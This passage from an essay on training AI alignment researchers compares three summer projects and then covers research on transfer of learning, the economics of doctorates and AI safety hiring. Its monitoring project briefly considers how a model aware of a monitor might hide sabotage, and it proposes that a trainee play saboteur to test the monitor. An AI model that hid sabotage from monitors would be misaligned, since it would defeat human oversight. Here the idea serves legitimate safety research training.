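The stricter estimates correct for journals' preference for positive results and use only studies in which the comparison group also did something demanding. Only three chess studies met that condition. A separate analysis, Sala and Gobet's *Working memory training in typically developing children*, found that gains on memory tasks were proportional to how closely the test resembled the training, much as Thorndike and Woodworth would have predicted.

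These results are evidence against the idea that studying a clock network improves a newcomer's thinking in general, but they are much less relevant to whether B prepares somebody for C. A memory drill has almost nothing in common with a reasoning test, whereas B and C share a programming language, much of their software and many ways of going wrong. Barnett and Ceci also considered it misguided to estimate a single effect size for far transfer, because studies differ on so many dimensions. The zero in the table applies to only one family of training programmes.

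Research on graduate students is closer to the case at hand. Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett (1988), in *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, tested students at the University of Michigan on reasoning problems, many from everyday life. One asked why the leading baseball batter averages about .450 two weeks into the season when nobody has ever finished a season that high. (A few lucky games make a big difference early on.) Another asked which fact would most embarrass a mayor who credits the police chief with a 12% fall in crime. (Crime fell by 18% in the two most similar cities nearby.)

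Over two years at Michigan, psychology students improved dramatically on such problems and medical students substantially, while law and chemistry students showed no clear improvement. Lehman and colleagues then compared first- and third-year students at the University of California, Los Angeles. In areas such as social and clinical psychology, first-year psychology students answered 40.5% of these questions correctly and third-years 64.2%. In areas of psychology closer to natural science, third-years did no better than first-years. The Los Angeles groups were small, and students at both universities were not randomly assigned to their subjects. But the Michigan researchers retested the same students, so differences between classes can't explain the improvement there.

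Lehman and colleagues think chemists did not improve because they rarely encounter uncertain evidence or causes that are hard to separate in their early training. Psychologists have to deal with both constantly. *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems* (Fong, Krantz and Nisbett, 1986) found that even short lessons on why large samples are more reliable than small ones improved people's reasoning about a wide range of ordinary situations. So some rules do carry over to very different problems, and alignment researchers need several of them, such as checking for a comparison group.

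### What each project would train

Nobody has measured which research skills people learn from projects like A, B and C. The entries below are judgments based on what a newcomer would spend the summer doing.

| Part of alignment research | A: replication | B: small model | C: monitoring question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding and running experiments | Yes | Yes, at a tiny scale | Yes, but with fewer attempts |
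| Statistics | Yes | Hardly | Yes |
| Reading a literature | One paper, very closely | Partly | Partly |
| Writing | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Choosing a question | No | Small ones only | Partly |
| Reasoning about more capable systems | No | No | A little |

The newcomer working on B learns to change one thing at a time and to test a guess before building on it. These habits should transfer to larger experiments, which involve the same steps. But the clock network has no prompts and trains in minutes, so the newcomer learns nothing about prompt formats or about managing a job that runs overnight on many processors.

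Project B is weakest at teaching statistics. A clock has twelve hours, so there are only 144 possible sums, and the newcomer can check them all without having to ask whether a sample is big enough. In this respect B resembles chemistry in the Michigan study, and C resembles psychology. Suppose the monitor in project C misses 3 of 40 sabotage attempts in short jobs and 7 of 40 in long ones. The difference is 10 percentage points, but its margin of error is about 14 points, so it could easily be chance. The long jobs may also contain harder code, which might explain the extra misses instead of their length. A mentor could partly fix B by having the newcomer train fifty copies of the network and check how many learn the same procedure.

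All three projects involve writing, but C's readers have to decide whether to change their monitor, and will probably complain if the report is unclear. The three differ less as reading practice. Project A requires close attention to one paper and to the details it omits, while B and C require searching for earlier work that might already answer the question.

None of the projects gives much practice at choosing an important question. In project B, the newcomer repeatedly chooses which part of the network to examine next, but the mentor has already judged the network worth examining. The safety team chose the question for project C, though the newcomer finds out whether the answer was useful.

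Reasoning about more capable systems is even harder to practise because those systems don't exist. A newcomer working on C can at least ask how a model with information about the monitor would hide its sabotage, and whether a monitor that detects sabotage by today's models would also detect it in a more capable one.

The earlier comparison of the three projects put B ahead because it improved the newcomer by 15% and C by only 8%, but it assumed that all of the improvement would carry over to later work. If everything learned on C carries over, B still adds more skill as long as more than about 53% (8 ÷ 15) of what it teaches carries over. But C's findings were also worth more, by enough to outweigh the extra mentor time it takes, so about 67% of what B teaches must carry over for B to stay ahead overall.

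### The case for practice problems

Some alignment researchers would go further than B and practise on problems that have nothing to do with AI. Raemon, who works on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues in *Feedbackloop-first Rationality* (2023) that important problems are often hard because people get little feedback on them, and that alignment is among the worst cases. Raemon proposes practising on problems with clear answers, reflecting on each mistake, and gradually moving to exercises that look more like the real work. The first exercises came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of physics puzzles that need little mathematics. Raemon tried to reach 95% confidence in each answer before looking it up.

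The idea of training on puzzles grew out of a colleague's suggestion that alignment researchers should prove themselves in a field such as physics or materials science, where others can judge their competence. Raemon recalls in *Feedback-loops, Deliberate Practice, and Transfer Learning* that many people objected that they had no time to spend months or years on a less important subject, and puzzles were meant to be a faster substitute.

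Raemon also commissioned a review of the evidence, *Transfer Learning in Humans* (2024), from a writer who goes by niplav. Its most encouraging finding comes from a meta-analysis of 2,183 people learning to program or use software. Trainees whose instructors encouraged them to make mistakes did better than those taught to avoid mistakes, by 0.44 standard deviations overall and by 0.80 on tasks that required them to adapt what they had learned. The advantage appeared only when trainees could clearly tell they had made a mistake. This supports projects like B, where mistakes do little harm and are obvious. But the studies compared two ways of learning the same software, so the 0.80 doesn't measure transfer to a different field.

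The evidence on judgment is less encouraging. Niplav quotes the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner, who write that judgment calibrated in one setting "transfers poorly, if at all, to another". People are well calibrated if things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Niplav looked for the research behind this claim about transfer and found only one example, about bridge players. Raemon became good at a calibration game within a couple of hours, but found that the skill didn't carry over well to questions that mattered personally.

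In *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and “Cope”*, Raemon describes giving three junior alignment researchers a level of the puzzle game *Baba Is You*. They had to write a complete plan before making a move. Each decided that the level was impossible unless some doubtful assumption was true, gave that assumption about a 70% chance, and was wrong. Each then did this twice more. If 70% had been the right figure and the predictions were independent, the chance of nine misses in a row would be about 1 in 50,000.

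Three people are too few to generalize from, and the game's levels are deliberately counterintuitive. A later group that included more experienced people did better, though several of them were also more pessimistic to begin with. Still, working in alignment had not taught these three to distrust a convenient assumption, at least in a puzzle. Raemon takes this as a reason for more practice, but it could equally mean that good habits in one kind of problem don't carry over to another.

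A direct test would help, and Raemon proposed a good one. A large group would work through several very different kinds of problem over a few months, each person in a random order. If practice transfers, people who do the physics puzzles last should do better on them than people who do them first. Raemon had not reported results from such a test by the time of the *Baba Is You* post, which acknowledges that the training had not yet produced an outcome that clearly helped.

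Individual reports mostly describe near transfer. One reader of *Feedbackloop-first Rationality* spent about ten hours on the puzzle game *Snakebird* and could then solve six bonus levels in the same game that had seemed impossible. Raemon is confident of having learned a more general skill, writing everything down when there is too much information to cope with, and of having used it for machine learning papers, physics puzzles and teaching. But Raemon had also tried various kinds of practice over about four years to improve at the video game *Downwell*, and reported no noticeable progress.

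A less ambitious approach is to use exercises drawn from alignment research itself. One exercise in *Alignment research exercises* is to explain why a well-known method for inferring people's goals doesn't solve the alignment problem. Such exercises give slower and vaguer feedback than a puzzle, but the skills they practice are closer to those the research requires.

### The case against

Critics of practice problems worry that they teach people to avoid confusing questions. One commenter on *Feedbackloop-first Rationality* pointed out that a puzzle comes with its question already worked out, whereas much of the difficulty in a young science is finding the right question. Darwin set out on the *Beagle* assuming that species were fixed, and it isn't obvious that any amount of practice at answering set questions would have changed his mind. The commenter thought that alignment was at a similarly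 early stage, and that people who insist on quick feedback would drop a confusing problem too soon or replace it with a tidier one.

Raemon replied that this was already happening, because researchers drift towards machine learning experiments with clear results, and that better exercises might make vaguer problems easier to work on. Another commenter guessed that practice on solved problems mostly helps with other solved problems, but admitted that Michael Faraday was a difficult counterexample, because he had excellent feedback and also chose excellent questions.

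A further objection was that a puzzle has no opponent, whereas an AI system trying to reach a goal may find the one flaw in a safety measure that nobody thought to test. The commenter who raised this thought that designing systems to withstand expert attackers would take too many resources to be useful as practice. A less demanding suggestion was to attack existing systems, for example by looking for flaws in a cryptocurrency or in the program that runs code in a web browser, or to compete with designs that other people had already optimised. Raemon liked the principle but thought several of the examples would take too long to learn. Project C could apply it with little effort by having the newcomer play the saboteur and try to get past the monitor.

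John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, makes a broader complaint in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024). He imagines two newcomers on a programme such as MATS. Alice works on getting an AI system to reveal what it knows even when the evidence people can see is misleading. After a few months she understands why this is hard, realises she is getting nowhere, and leaves for policy work. Bob works on having AI systems debate each other to help a human judge. He gets some small but tangible results, so he stays and funders keep paying him. If this happens across a field, most of the people who remain will be working on easy questions, whether or not those questions matter.

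Wentworth assumes that most of the field is working on the wrong problems, which many of its members would dispute. Researchers can also deliberately produce some failures in today's models and measure whether a remedy works, so a problem with good feedback isn't necessarily trivial. But the story of Alice and Bob doesn't depend on Wentworth's view of the field. Project B appeals to mentors because a beginner will finish it, and a programme that rewards finished projects will keep more people like Bob than like Alice. A funder could reduce the problem by treating a clear account of why attempts to answer a question failed as a good result.

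If small research projects led newcomers to prefer easy questions, that would be negative transfer, in which practice at one task makes people worse at another. For instance, people used to driving on the right can have trouble driving on the left. No study has tested whether small research projects have this effect.

Wentworth doubts that training can fix this quickly. In Wentworth's experience, the people who make progress on the hardest problems are about as skilled as a physics postdoc, and nothing replaces the years of technical study needed to reach that level. This is a claim of far transfer, from physics to alignment, but after much longer training than any fellowship provides.

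### People who changed topic

Nobody seems to have tracked alignment researchers as they moved from small or academic projects to central ones, but there are data on other scientists. *The pivot penalty in research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found that the impact of new work fell steeply the further researchers moved from their previous work. Nature Asia (2025) reports that the study covered 25.8 million papers and 1.7 million patents, and that papers were less likely to reach the most-cited 5% after a big move than after a small one. Papers on COVID-19 had more impact than most, but they too had less impact the further the researchers had moved from their own fields.

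Lost skill is only one possible reason why researchers do worse after changing fields. *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous referee's report, suggests that the timing of rewards and the changing preferences of journals may also matter. Researchers also have fewer contacts and less of a reputation in a new field, but this explains less for beginners, who have little reputation to lose. Yet *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that students who changed discipline on entering a doctorate were less likely to graduate and no more likely to publish exceptional work.

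These findings count somewhat against Wentworth's hopes for physicists, although citations may be a poor measure of progress on the problems Wentworth cares about. They matter less for someone who moves from B to C after one summer, since both projects are in machine learning. They suggest that a newcomer who wants to work on monitoring should not spend several years on tiny networks first.

### What would show that transfer had failed

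Raemon's random-order test would work for research projects as well as puzzles. Half of a group of newcomers could do a short version of B and then one of C, while the other half did them in reverse order. If B prepares people for C, those who do C second should reach a sound answer sooner, or make fewer mistakes, than those who start with it. If a large enough group showed no such advantage, B would have failed as training for C, even if everyone had become good at explaining clock networks. An advantage would be harder to interpret, since it might come from twelve more weeks around researchers. A third group that spent the first period reading and attending talks would help separate the effect of B from the effect of that extra time.

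Judgment needs a different test, similar to the earlier idea of having fellows assess project proposals before and after a programme. Before and after B, newcomers would choose from a list of questions about language models, some easy and unimportant, others important but hard to start. Safety teams would have rated the questions beforehand, and the newcomers would not see the ratings. If the newcomers chose no better after B, it would have taught them little about which questions matter. If they picked the easy, unimportant ones more often than before, and a comparison group did not, the transfer would be negative, because B would have worsened their judgment, which is the hardest part of research to teach.

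## The PhD as joint production of research and researchers

A doctoral student spends several years learning to do research, usually by producing results that other people want. An afternoon's work may produce a graph for the laboratory's next paper and teach the student to recognise a faulty experiment. Economists call this joint production, meaning that one activity yields two products, as raising sheep yields wool and meat.

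A PhD produces research and a researcher jointly, so it is impossible to say what either one cost. Black and Stephan (2010) estimated in *The Economics of University Science and the Role of Foreign Graduate Students* that each extra graduate student cost an American laboratory about $37,000 a year, including tuition, or $185,000 over five years. Suppose an experienced researcher could have written the same papers for $120,000, and a course without research could have trained the student equally well for $90,000. Buying the two separately would cost $210,000, so the doctorate saves $25,000.

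The cost of the training depends on what the laboratory wanted anyway. If it wanted the papers, the training cost the extra $65,000. If it wanted a trained researcher, the training cost $90,000 and the papers cost the other $95,000. Both ways of dividing the cost are reasonable. A funder can only ask whether the papers and the researcher are together worth $185,000, and whether the same money could buy a better combination. It makes no sense to use the student's learning to excuse weak papers and then use the papers to excuse poor training.

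The supervisor also controls the balance between research output and training. A student who repeats a familiar experiment will probably finish a paper sooner and learn less than one who has to master a new method. The supervisor and the student may want different balances, and who pays for the training affects whose preference prevails.

### Who pays for training

In *Investment in Human Capital*, Becker (1962) divided training at work into two kinds. General training, such as a doctor's internship, makes a worker more productive at many employers. Specific training, such as learning an organisation's own procedures, raises productivity mainly at the employer that provides it.

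An employer that gives general training in a competitive market must then pay the worker what rivals would offer, so it never gets its money back. Becker concluded that such employers would provide general training only if the trainees paid for it, which they do by accepting less than they could earn elsewhere:

wage during training = value of what the trainee could have produced − cost of the training

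If a trainee could do $60,000 of work in a year, and training uses $20,000 worth of materials and of the trainee's and teacher's time, the wage is $40,000. With specific training, rival employers have no reason to offer a higher wage, so the employer can recover the cost as long as the worker stays. A worker who paid for the training would lose the investment if fired. Becker therefore expected the worker and employer to share both the cost and the return.

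Most of what a doctoral student learns, such as statistics, writing and experimental design, is general knowledge that is useful in almost any laboratory, unlike knowledge of one group's code. The theory predicts that students will bear much of the cost of this general training. Low stipends fit that prediction, though universities and governments also subsidise doctorates.

Fellowships deliberately break Becker's rule. MATS pays people while they learn skills that any AI company would value, and it cannot charge the companies that later hire them. Becker's example was the American military, which paid much of the cost of training pilots and mechanics and then offered them less than civilian employers did. It recruited trainees easily but lost many of them afterwards. Well over 90% of commercial airline pilots in the United States had received much of their training in the armed forces.

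A philanthropic funder wants the whole field to benefit, so it doesn't mind if its fellows leave for another safety organisation. It has the military's retention problem only when they leave the field. Becker also expected anyone who paid for general training to attract too many applicants. Fellowships certainly do, though a shortage of mentors would have the same effect.

### Why a supervisor might teach slowly

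Becker's trainee pays for training by accepting a lower wage, but a student without savings can accept only a limited cut. The student also can't credibly promise to pay later, because they can leave once they know everything. In *Relational knowledge transfers*, Garicano and Rayo (2017) model how a purely self-interested expert would respond. Although the expert could teach everything on the first day, they teach a little for free and then release the rest gradually in return for work, so that the novice always has a reason to stay.

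A simplified version of the model shows how long this takes. Suppose a fully trained person produces one unit of work a year, both people discount the future at an interest rate *r*, and training lasts *T* years. A novice who leaves at time *t* keeps whatever they can produce with what they know by then. A novice who stays gets nothing until graduation and one unit a year afterwards, which at time *t* is worth the same as *e*^(−*r*(*T* − *t*)) units a year starting immediately. The expert can let the novice's productivity rise to that level, but if it went any higher the novice would leave. Until graduation the expert keeps everything the novice produces, so the value of the arrangement to the expert at the start is

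∫ *e*^(−*rt*) × *e*^(−*r*(*T* − *t*)) d*t* = *T* × *e*^(−*rT*), from *t* = 0 to *T*

A longer apprenticeship gives the expert more years of work, but from a novice who knows less at the beginning. The best length for the expert is *T* = 1/*r*. At an interest rate of 20% that is five years, and the free lesson at the start teaches the novice enough to produce 1/*e*, or about 37%, of a trained person's output. If both are more patient and the rate is 10%, the apprenticeship lasts ten years. All of this delay is waste, because in the model the expert could teach everything immediately.

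Real supervisors have reasons to teach faster. One is that other academics judge them partly by what their students go on to do. *Relational Knowledge Transfers* (Garicano and Rayo, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, also considers teams in which a better-trained novice helps the expert's own work, for instance by asking fewer questions. In such teams, the expert teaches faster when the novice's knowledge helps more.

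Later models explain why apprentices do so much routine work. In Fudenberg and Rayo (2019), *Training and Effort Dynamics in Apprenticeship*, the novice gets training in exchange for low wages and inefficiently hard work, some of it on tasks that require none of the expert's knowledge. Rayo told Kellogg Insight that because the master deliberately trains the novice slowly, the novice knows little for a long time, and the master profits by giving them menial tasks. This assumes that the master still needs a person for those tasks, which AI is making less certain.

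*Working to learn* (Fudenberg, Georgiadis and Rayo, 2021) applied the idea to doctorates. Students often spend the first phase almost entirely on learning, with plenty of attention from faculty, and later take on grading or menial laboratory work. In the model, the later work partly repays the stipend that students received before they were of much use. Even the contract that is best for the student includes a phase of slow learning, because without it nobody would pay them so well at the start. Some routine work in the fourth year therefore doesn't prove that a supervisor is exploiting the student. None of these papers measured how fast real supervisors teach, so they explain why a conflict could arise but don't show how common it is.

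Supervisors influence the topic as well as the pace. Larivière's *On the shoulders of students* describes a survey of 104 graduate students in Quebec, more than 92% of whom had help from their supervisors in defining their research projects. Most beginners need that help. But suppose a professor has a grant to build monitors for AI-written code, and a student has already built three. The professor has good reason to ask that student for a fourth, since the student could build it in two months and a new recruit would need six. The student would learn more by investigating whether monitors are the right approach at all, but that might produce no paper.

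### How much research students do

Larivière's study covered all 27,393 doctoral students enrolled in Quebec between 2000 and 2007. They wrote or co-wrote about a third of the province's papers. The share was about 30% in both health and the natural sciences and engineering, 19% in the social sciences and 13% in the arts and humanities. In health, 63% of students published at least one paper during the doctorate, compared with 40% in the natural sciences and engineering.

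The study credits students with every paper that has a student author, so their contribution was at most a third, and their true share of the work was probably much smaller. Papers with a student author had 18.9 authors on average, compared with 9.8 for the rest, mainly because of huge physics collaborations. Quebec also had roughly as many doctoral students as professors. The figures may not apply to alignment, because the database covered conference papers poorly and machine learning researchers publish much of their work at conferences.

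Students who published more during the doctorate were more likely to finish it and tended to publish more afterwards. Larivière treats this as a sign that taking part in research turns students into researchers. That may be true, but more able students would probably publish more at both stages anyway.

Laboratories depend on students partly because students are cheap. Black and Stephan report that across 415 laboratories connected with a nanotechnology centre, the average group had twelve technical staff besides its leader, half of them graduate students. A postdoc, a researcher on a temporary contract after the doctorate, cost about $52,000 a year, $15,000 more than a student. The US government also encouraged labs to use students in the 1980s, when the National Science Foundation, a major research funder, told scientists that it would rather pay for graduate students than for technicians.

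Professors with more staff seem to publish more papers. Zhang, Wapman and colleagues (2022), in *Labor advantages drive the greater productivity of faculty at elite universities*, studied nearly 79,000 American professors. Those in prestigious departments had more funded students and postdocs, ran larger groups and published more. But they did not publish substantially more papers without their group members, and the individual members were not substantially more productive either.

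Differences in talent could have produced part of this pattern, so the researchers also looked at professors who moved. According to *Young Male and Female Scientists* (2023), they paired mid-career professors who had moved to places with more available labour with others who had moved to places with less. The results again suggested that labour was the explanation. But professors choose their moves, and one who plans to expand their group may look for a department with more students.

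A professor whose career depends on papers has a reason to recruit students even without the time to teach them. Zhang told Physics World about a concern that large groups write more papers, win bigger grants and recruit more people. This cycle would harm training if Ma and colleagues are right that students do worse when their mentor has many other students.

Counting papers may also undervalue what students do. *Bringing the lab back in* (Conti and Liu, 2015) uses staff lists for 119 laboratory heads in MIT's biology department from 1966 to 2000. Postdocs accounted for most of the publications, and graduate students added little to the total. For papers in *Science*, *Nature* or *Cell*, however, graduate students contributed as much as postdocs who had won their own fellowships, while other postdocs made no detectable difference. The study covers only one elite department, and exciting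 laboratories may have attracted more students. Still, the results suggest that a student's research is more than practice.

### The argument over PhDs in alignment

Adam Gleave, who runs the safety research organisation FAR.AI, has argued that more people getting into AI safety should do a PhD. The argument is about research leads, who come up with ideas, choose between them and decide what to do when the results arrive. Gleave considers a PhD excellent preparation for that role and usually better than the alternatives. In late 2024, *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* recommended Gleave's argument to junior researchers.

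A good supervisor gives a PhD student quick feedback on ideas that might take six months to test. The student also has three to five years of fairly secure funding, enough time to try two or more ambitious agendas and recover if one fails. To publish, they must explain their work to people outside the safety community. Independent researchers are also free to choose their own agendas but have no mentor, while engineers in companies may have excellent colleagues but usually work on somebody else's ideas.

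Gleave makes several exceptions. Someone who wants to be an outstanding engineer will learn faster on a strong team, and many jobs in operations, communications and management don't require a doctorate. A job at a top safety nonprofit is probably better than a place at a low-ranked university where nobody works on safety. Even a good doctorate mostly teaches students to predict whether a project will work, and teaches them little about whether the result would matter for safety. A doctorate could make someone very good at carrying out project B, the small network, without teaching them to ask whether project C, the monitoring question, would be more useful.

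One critic replied that many doctorates teach bad habits, including obscure writing and possessiveness about ideas, and that almost any job would be better preparation than working under a poor supervisor. Gleave agreed that students should avoid such supervisors but disagreed that the alternatives were better, because even a mediocre doctorate drills people in using proper baselines, repeating runs with different random seeds and reporting confidence intervals. Gleave often finds these practices missing from safety research by people who have had neither a doctorate nor close mentoring. Gleave also acknowledged that graduates may do well partly because universities admit capable people.

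*Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD*, a later post, was written by someone who started a doctorate in technical AI safety in Germany and quit. The post describes projects that last months or years before anyone can tell whether they worked, and perhaps one meeting a week with a supervisor who may not know the topic. Depending on the country, a doctorate takes three to seven years. Academics also lack the computing power and model access that companies have, and hear less about which safety problems are urgent. Some students have little freedom because a professor has hired them for a particular grant. The author is less confident that the criticisms apply outside Germany.

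Gleave and this author disagree less about learning than their conclusions suggest. The post also recommends a doctorate as a way to build research taste, because students can have ideas, watch them fail and have more. The author's complaint about slow feedback mostly concerns finished projects, whereas Gleave has in mind a supervisor who comments on proposals every week. A PhD is likely to match Gleave's version if the supervisor is attentive, and to be closer to the German experience if the supervisor is absent. The studies of mentor quality in Germany and Japan also suggest that applicants will learn more from their prospective supervisor's record than from averages across all doctorates.

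How much a lack of computing power limits academics depends on the topic. In the comments, the post's author called it a medium-sized problem, since academics can often show that an idea works on a small model and then hope that someone with more resources adopts it. Interpretability and attempts to break existing models need less computing power. Still, the author had not tried many experiments they had in mind because they expected to lack the resources.

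The post also makes an unusual argument for a doctorate, based on who would otherwise fill the position. A safety organisation that rejects one applicant will probably hire another who cares about safety, but a university may give a PhD place to someone with no interest in safety. A safety-minded student who takes that place therefore adds a person to the field. The argument holds only if the student would not otherwise have found a safety job and works on safety during or after the degree.

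A PhD is a long commitment, but *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* says students can leave if it goes badly or something better comes up. It warns that leaving may upset a supervisor and harm the safety community, presumably because the supervisor may hesitate to take another student from it. The German student had decided at the start to reconsider later, which helped them leave, but thinks many others stay because quitting feels like failure.

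The economics of apprenticeship suggests that the degree itself is another reason for students to stay. In Garicano and Rayo's model, a novice can leave at any time with everything they have learned. A doctoral student who leaves in the fourth year keeps the skills but loses the degree, so a supervisor can use the degree to hold them even after the teaching has mostly stopped. The option to leave is worth most in the first year or two, when the student has made little progress toward the degree.

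### Doctorates, fellowships and engineering jobs

The entries below on skill and freedom are judgments drawn largely from these arguments.

| | Doctorate | Fellowship | Research engineering job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 3 to 7 years | Weeks or months | Open-ended |
| Output | Several papers, which users may never adopt | One project, perhaps a paper | Work that the employer can use directly |
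| Main gain in skill | Developing and defending ideas | A first project under close guidance | Engineering and running experiments |
| Freedom to choose the topic | High, unless a grant fixes it | Depends on the mentor | Usually low |
| Who pays | Universities, grants and the student, through low pay | Mostly philanthropy | The employer, in return for the work |

Black and Stephan's 2007 figure of $37,000 a year is nearly $60,000 after inflation. A five-year doctorate at that rate costs about $300,000, roughly what it takes to cover the stipend and compute of seven MATS fellows at $43,200 each. But a safety funder rarely has to pay the whole amount. The Cooperative AI Foundation gives at most $40,000 a year for three years, or $120,000, which is slightly less than the cost of three fellows. If a university would have paid for the doctorate anyway, the safety field mainly loses whatever else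 the student could have done with the time. That loss is small if the student would have been doing similar research elsewhere, and large if they spend five years on an unrelated topic and turn down a job in alignment.

Charities that pay for doctorates also need to know what their money adds. In a separate study of Quebec, Larivière found that doctoral students with scholarships published more papers than other students and were more likely to graduate, but the impact of their papers differed only slightly. Among students who had published at least one paper, funding was not clearly linked to finishing the degree. Scholarships may also go to students who would have published more anyway, which could explain the extra papers.

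People can combine these routes. A commenter on *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* pointed out that students can attend fellowships during a doctorate, and recommended that prospective students first work in an ordinary job to find out whether they want to do research or just don't want to leave university. Gleave also thinks a year or two as an engineer can be a good start, since companies often teach engineering faster and better than universities.

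The length of a doctorate also makes it easier to justify a project that is mainly training. Twelve weeks on project B would take up a whole summer fellowship but less than 5% of a five-year doctorate. The student would then have years to apply what they had learned to questions like project C, unless the supervisor kept them working on small networks because they could now produce papers on that subject quickly.

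## Limits set by mentors and jobs

Project B, the small network, may make a newcomer a better researcher. Alignment research benefits from that only if an organisation has a post for them and someone there has time to supervise them.

### Ten placements, two researchers

Suppose ten people finish a fellowship and all get jobs at safety organisations. Without them, the employers would have filled eight of the posts with other applicants about as good and left two empty. The fellowship can truthfully report ten placements, but it has added only two researchers to the field, because the other eight fellows displaced other applicants.

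The eight runners-up may find other safety jobs, but that helps only if those jobs would otherwise have stayed empty. If not, the runners-up displace other people, and eventually eight people end up without a post in the field. If the programme spends $43,200 on each fellow's stipend and compute, as MATS does, it has paid that amount per placement but $216,000 per additional researcher. It gets a little more for its money if the fellows are better than the people they displaced. If the eight fellows who displaced someone are each 5% better, together they add the equivalent of another 0.4 of a researcher.

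Displacement also changes the earlier estimate for a single project. Raising a newcomer's chance of staying in the field by ten percentage points seemed to be worth 0.8 researcher-years, against 0.19 for better skills. If employers would have filled four in five posts with someone else anyway, that increase is worth only 0.16. The 0.19 is unchanged for someone who would have had a post anyway, because nobody loses a job when an existing researcher improves.

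### Why posts stay empty

Nobody has measured how many posts would stay empty, but *New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026) offers some evidence from interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and 7 people who lead organisations or recruit for them. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post, and one hiring manager routinely found at least 20 people per round who looked ready for the next stage. Even so, posts stayed vacant for months, and some employers preferred a vacancy to the risk of a bad hire. Most of the professionals had come forward after an earlier article about hiring problems, so they may have been unusually frustrated.

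The best explanation comes from John Teichman, who interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS in late 2025. They came from AI companies, nonprofits, think tanks and government, and most worked on the technical side. Teichman found that organisations were short of senior people who could supervise others. Each can take on only a few juniors before the quality of supervision drops, so organisations look for candidates who need hardly any supervision, and rely heavily on recommendations from colleagues who have worked with them. Some large organisations had enough supervisors to take on more juniors but could not get approval for more staff. The report gives impressions rather than counts, and MATS chose the organisations.

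BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* similarly concluded that employers most want people who can lead work independently from the start. In a January 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, MATS director Kidd said employers had told MATS that they had money and a clear need, but that applicants were not good enough to justify the extra management.

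Rapid growth makes this worse. Kidd said that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling every year, so at least two-thirds of its members had been there for less than a year. Kidd believed that one person on the team had 18 direct reports. Meeting each of them for an hour a week would take nearly half of a 40-hour week.

How much a fellow displaces other researchers depends on what limits hiring. If too few applicants are good enough, a qualified fellow fills a post that would have stayed vacant. If the limit is supervisors' time or approved headcount, another good junior researcher mostly takes a place from someone else. A fellow who can supervise others adds more than one researcher, because they make room for further hires. If the employer would have found someone equally good six months later, the fellow has added only six months of work.

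Project B could therefore make a newcomer much better at experiments without making them much easier to employ. Someone who can analyze a small network with a mentor's guidance may still need that guidance in their first job.

### Vacancies and applicants

More jobs are being advertised, but fellows far outnumber them. 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025) counted an average of 63 new AI roles a month on its job board in 2023 and 105 in 2024. Żurek's *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026) lists research among the main skills in 43% of the AI safety and security postings on the same board from March 2023 to March 2026, or about 520 postings a year. With 2,000 to 2,500 people finishing research fellowships in 2026, there are four or five fellows per research posting.

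The true ratio could be quite different. Some postings lead to several hires, many jobs never appear on the board, and the fellowship figures double-count some people. But fellows also compete with experienced researchers for those 520 postings.

Few AI safety jobs seem to be for beginners. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) collected 69 vacancies from the recruitment systems of eight safety organisations on 17 June 2026. Only 6%, or about four, had an entry-level title or asked for no more than two years' experience, while 46% had a senior title. Eight organisations are a small sample, and the snapshot leaves out jobs that employers fill through their contacts.

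Conor Barnes's (2025) survey of leaders of AI organisations, *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, was more encouraging. Several leaders thought one to three years of building a relevant skill, plus a short course or fellowship, could be enough to get hired. But they made an exception for technical research, which projects A, B and C prepare people for.

### What a mentor's time costs

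Fellowships do not seem short of people willing to mentor. For its winter 2024–25 programme, MATS heard from 87 would-be mentors who wanted 223 fellows in total, but it expected to admit only 80 fellows. Kidd reports in *AI safety undervalues founders* that MATS accepted 27% of prospective mentors for winter 2026. MATS had 20 mentors for 63 fellows in winter 2023–24 and about 100 mentors for 120 fellows by summer 2026.

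This is compatible with Teichman's finding. A fellowship mentor gives an hour or two a week over one summer, whereas an employer has to supervise a junior for years. Fellowship places are therefore easier to add than junior jobs, and adding only the places means more people compete for those jobs. Not every volunteer is a good mentor, either. Alumni told MATS in 2024 that the less valuable mentors generally had very little time or less mentoring experience.

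The earlier comparison of the three projects counted an hour of the mentor's time as five hours of a junior researcher's time, but the right figure depends on what the mentor would otherwise have done. Five may be too high if the mentor would have spent the hour on routine coding, and it is far too low if they would have redirected a whole team away from a dead end.

If an hour of a mentor's time is worth twenty junior hours instead of five, mentoring uses the equivalent of 0.20 researcher-years for A or B and 0.40 for C. With the other inputs unchanged, B comes out at 0.10, A at 0.04 and C at −0.15. A severe shortage of mentors therefore strengthens the case for B, as long as B needs only half as much supervision as C.

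Mentors also benefit from the projects they supervise. At the original rate of five, C's findings were worth 0.10 researcher-years, the same as the mentor's time, while B's were worth only a fifth of the mentor's time. A mentor who wants useful results will prefer C, or may just want help with their own work. Kidd wrote in the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders* that one mentor whom MATS dropped had seemed to want an engineering assistant more than a research scholar. An assistant who spends the summer on the mentor's code saves the mentor time but gets little practice at deciding what to do next.

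Research managers can replace some of a mentor's time. MATS found that they helped fellows more during the extension, partly because mentors were less involved by then. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* says that a good research manager needn't be a great researcher, but it lists research managers among the hardest people to find.

### Shortages outside research

Żurek's review found a strong supply of junior researchers and shortages almost everywhere else. Organisations struggle to find heads of operations, and without one they may be unable to hire more researchers. Only about 30 to 60 people worldwide make grants in AI safety, too few to assess all the promising proposals. Żurek found no solid data showing that the field has too few founders. Much of the review relies on material from Kidd and MATS, so it does not independently confirm Teichman's interviews.

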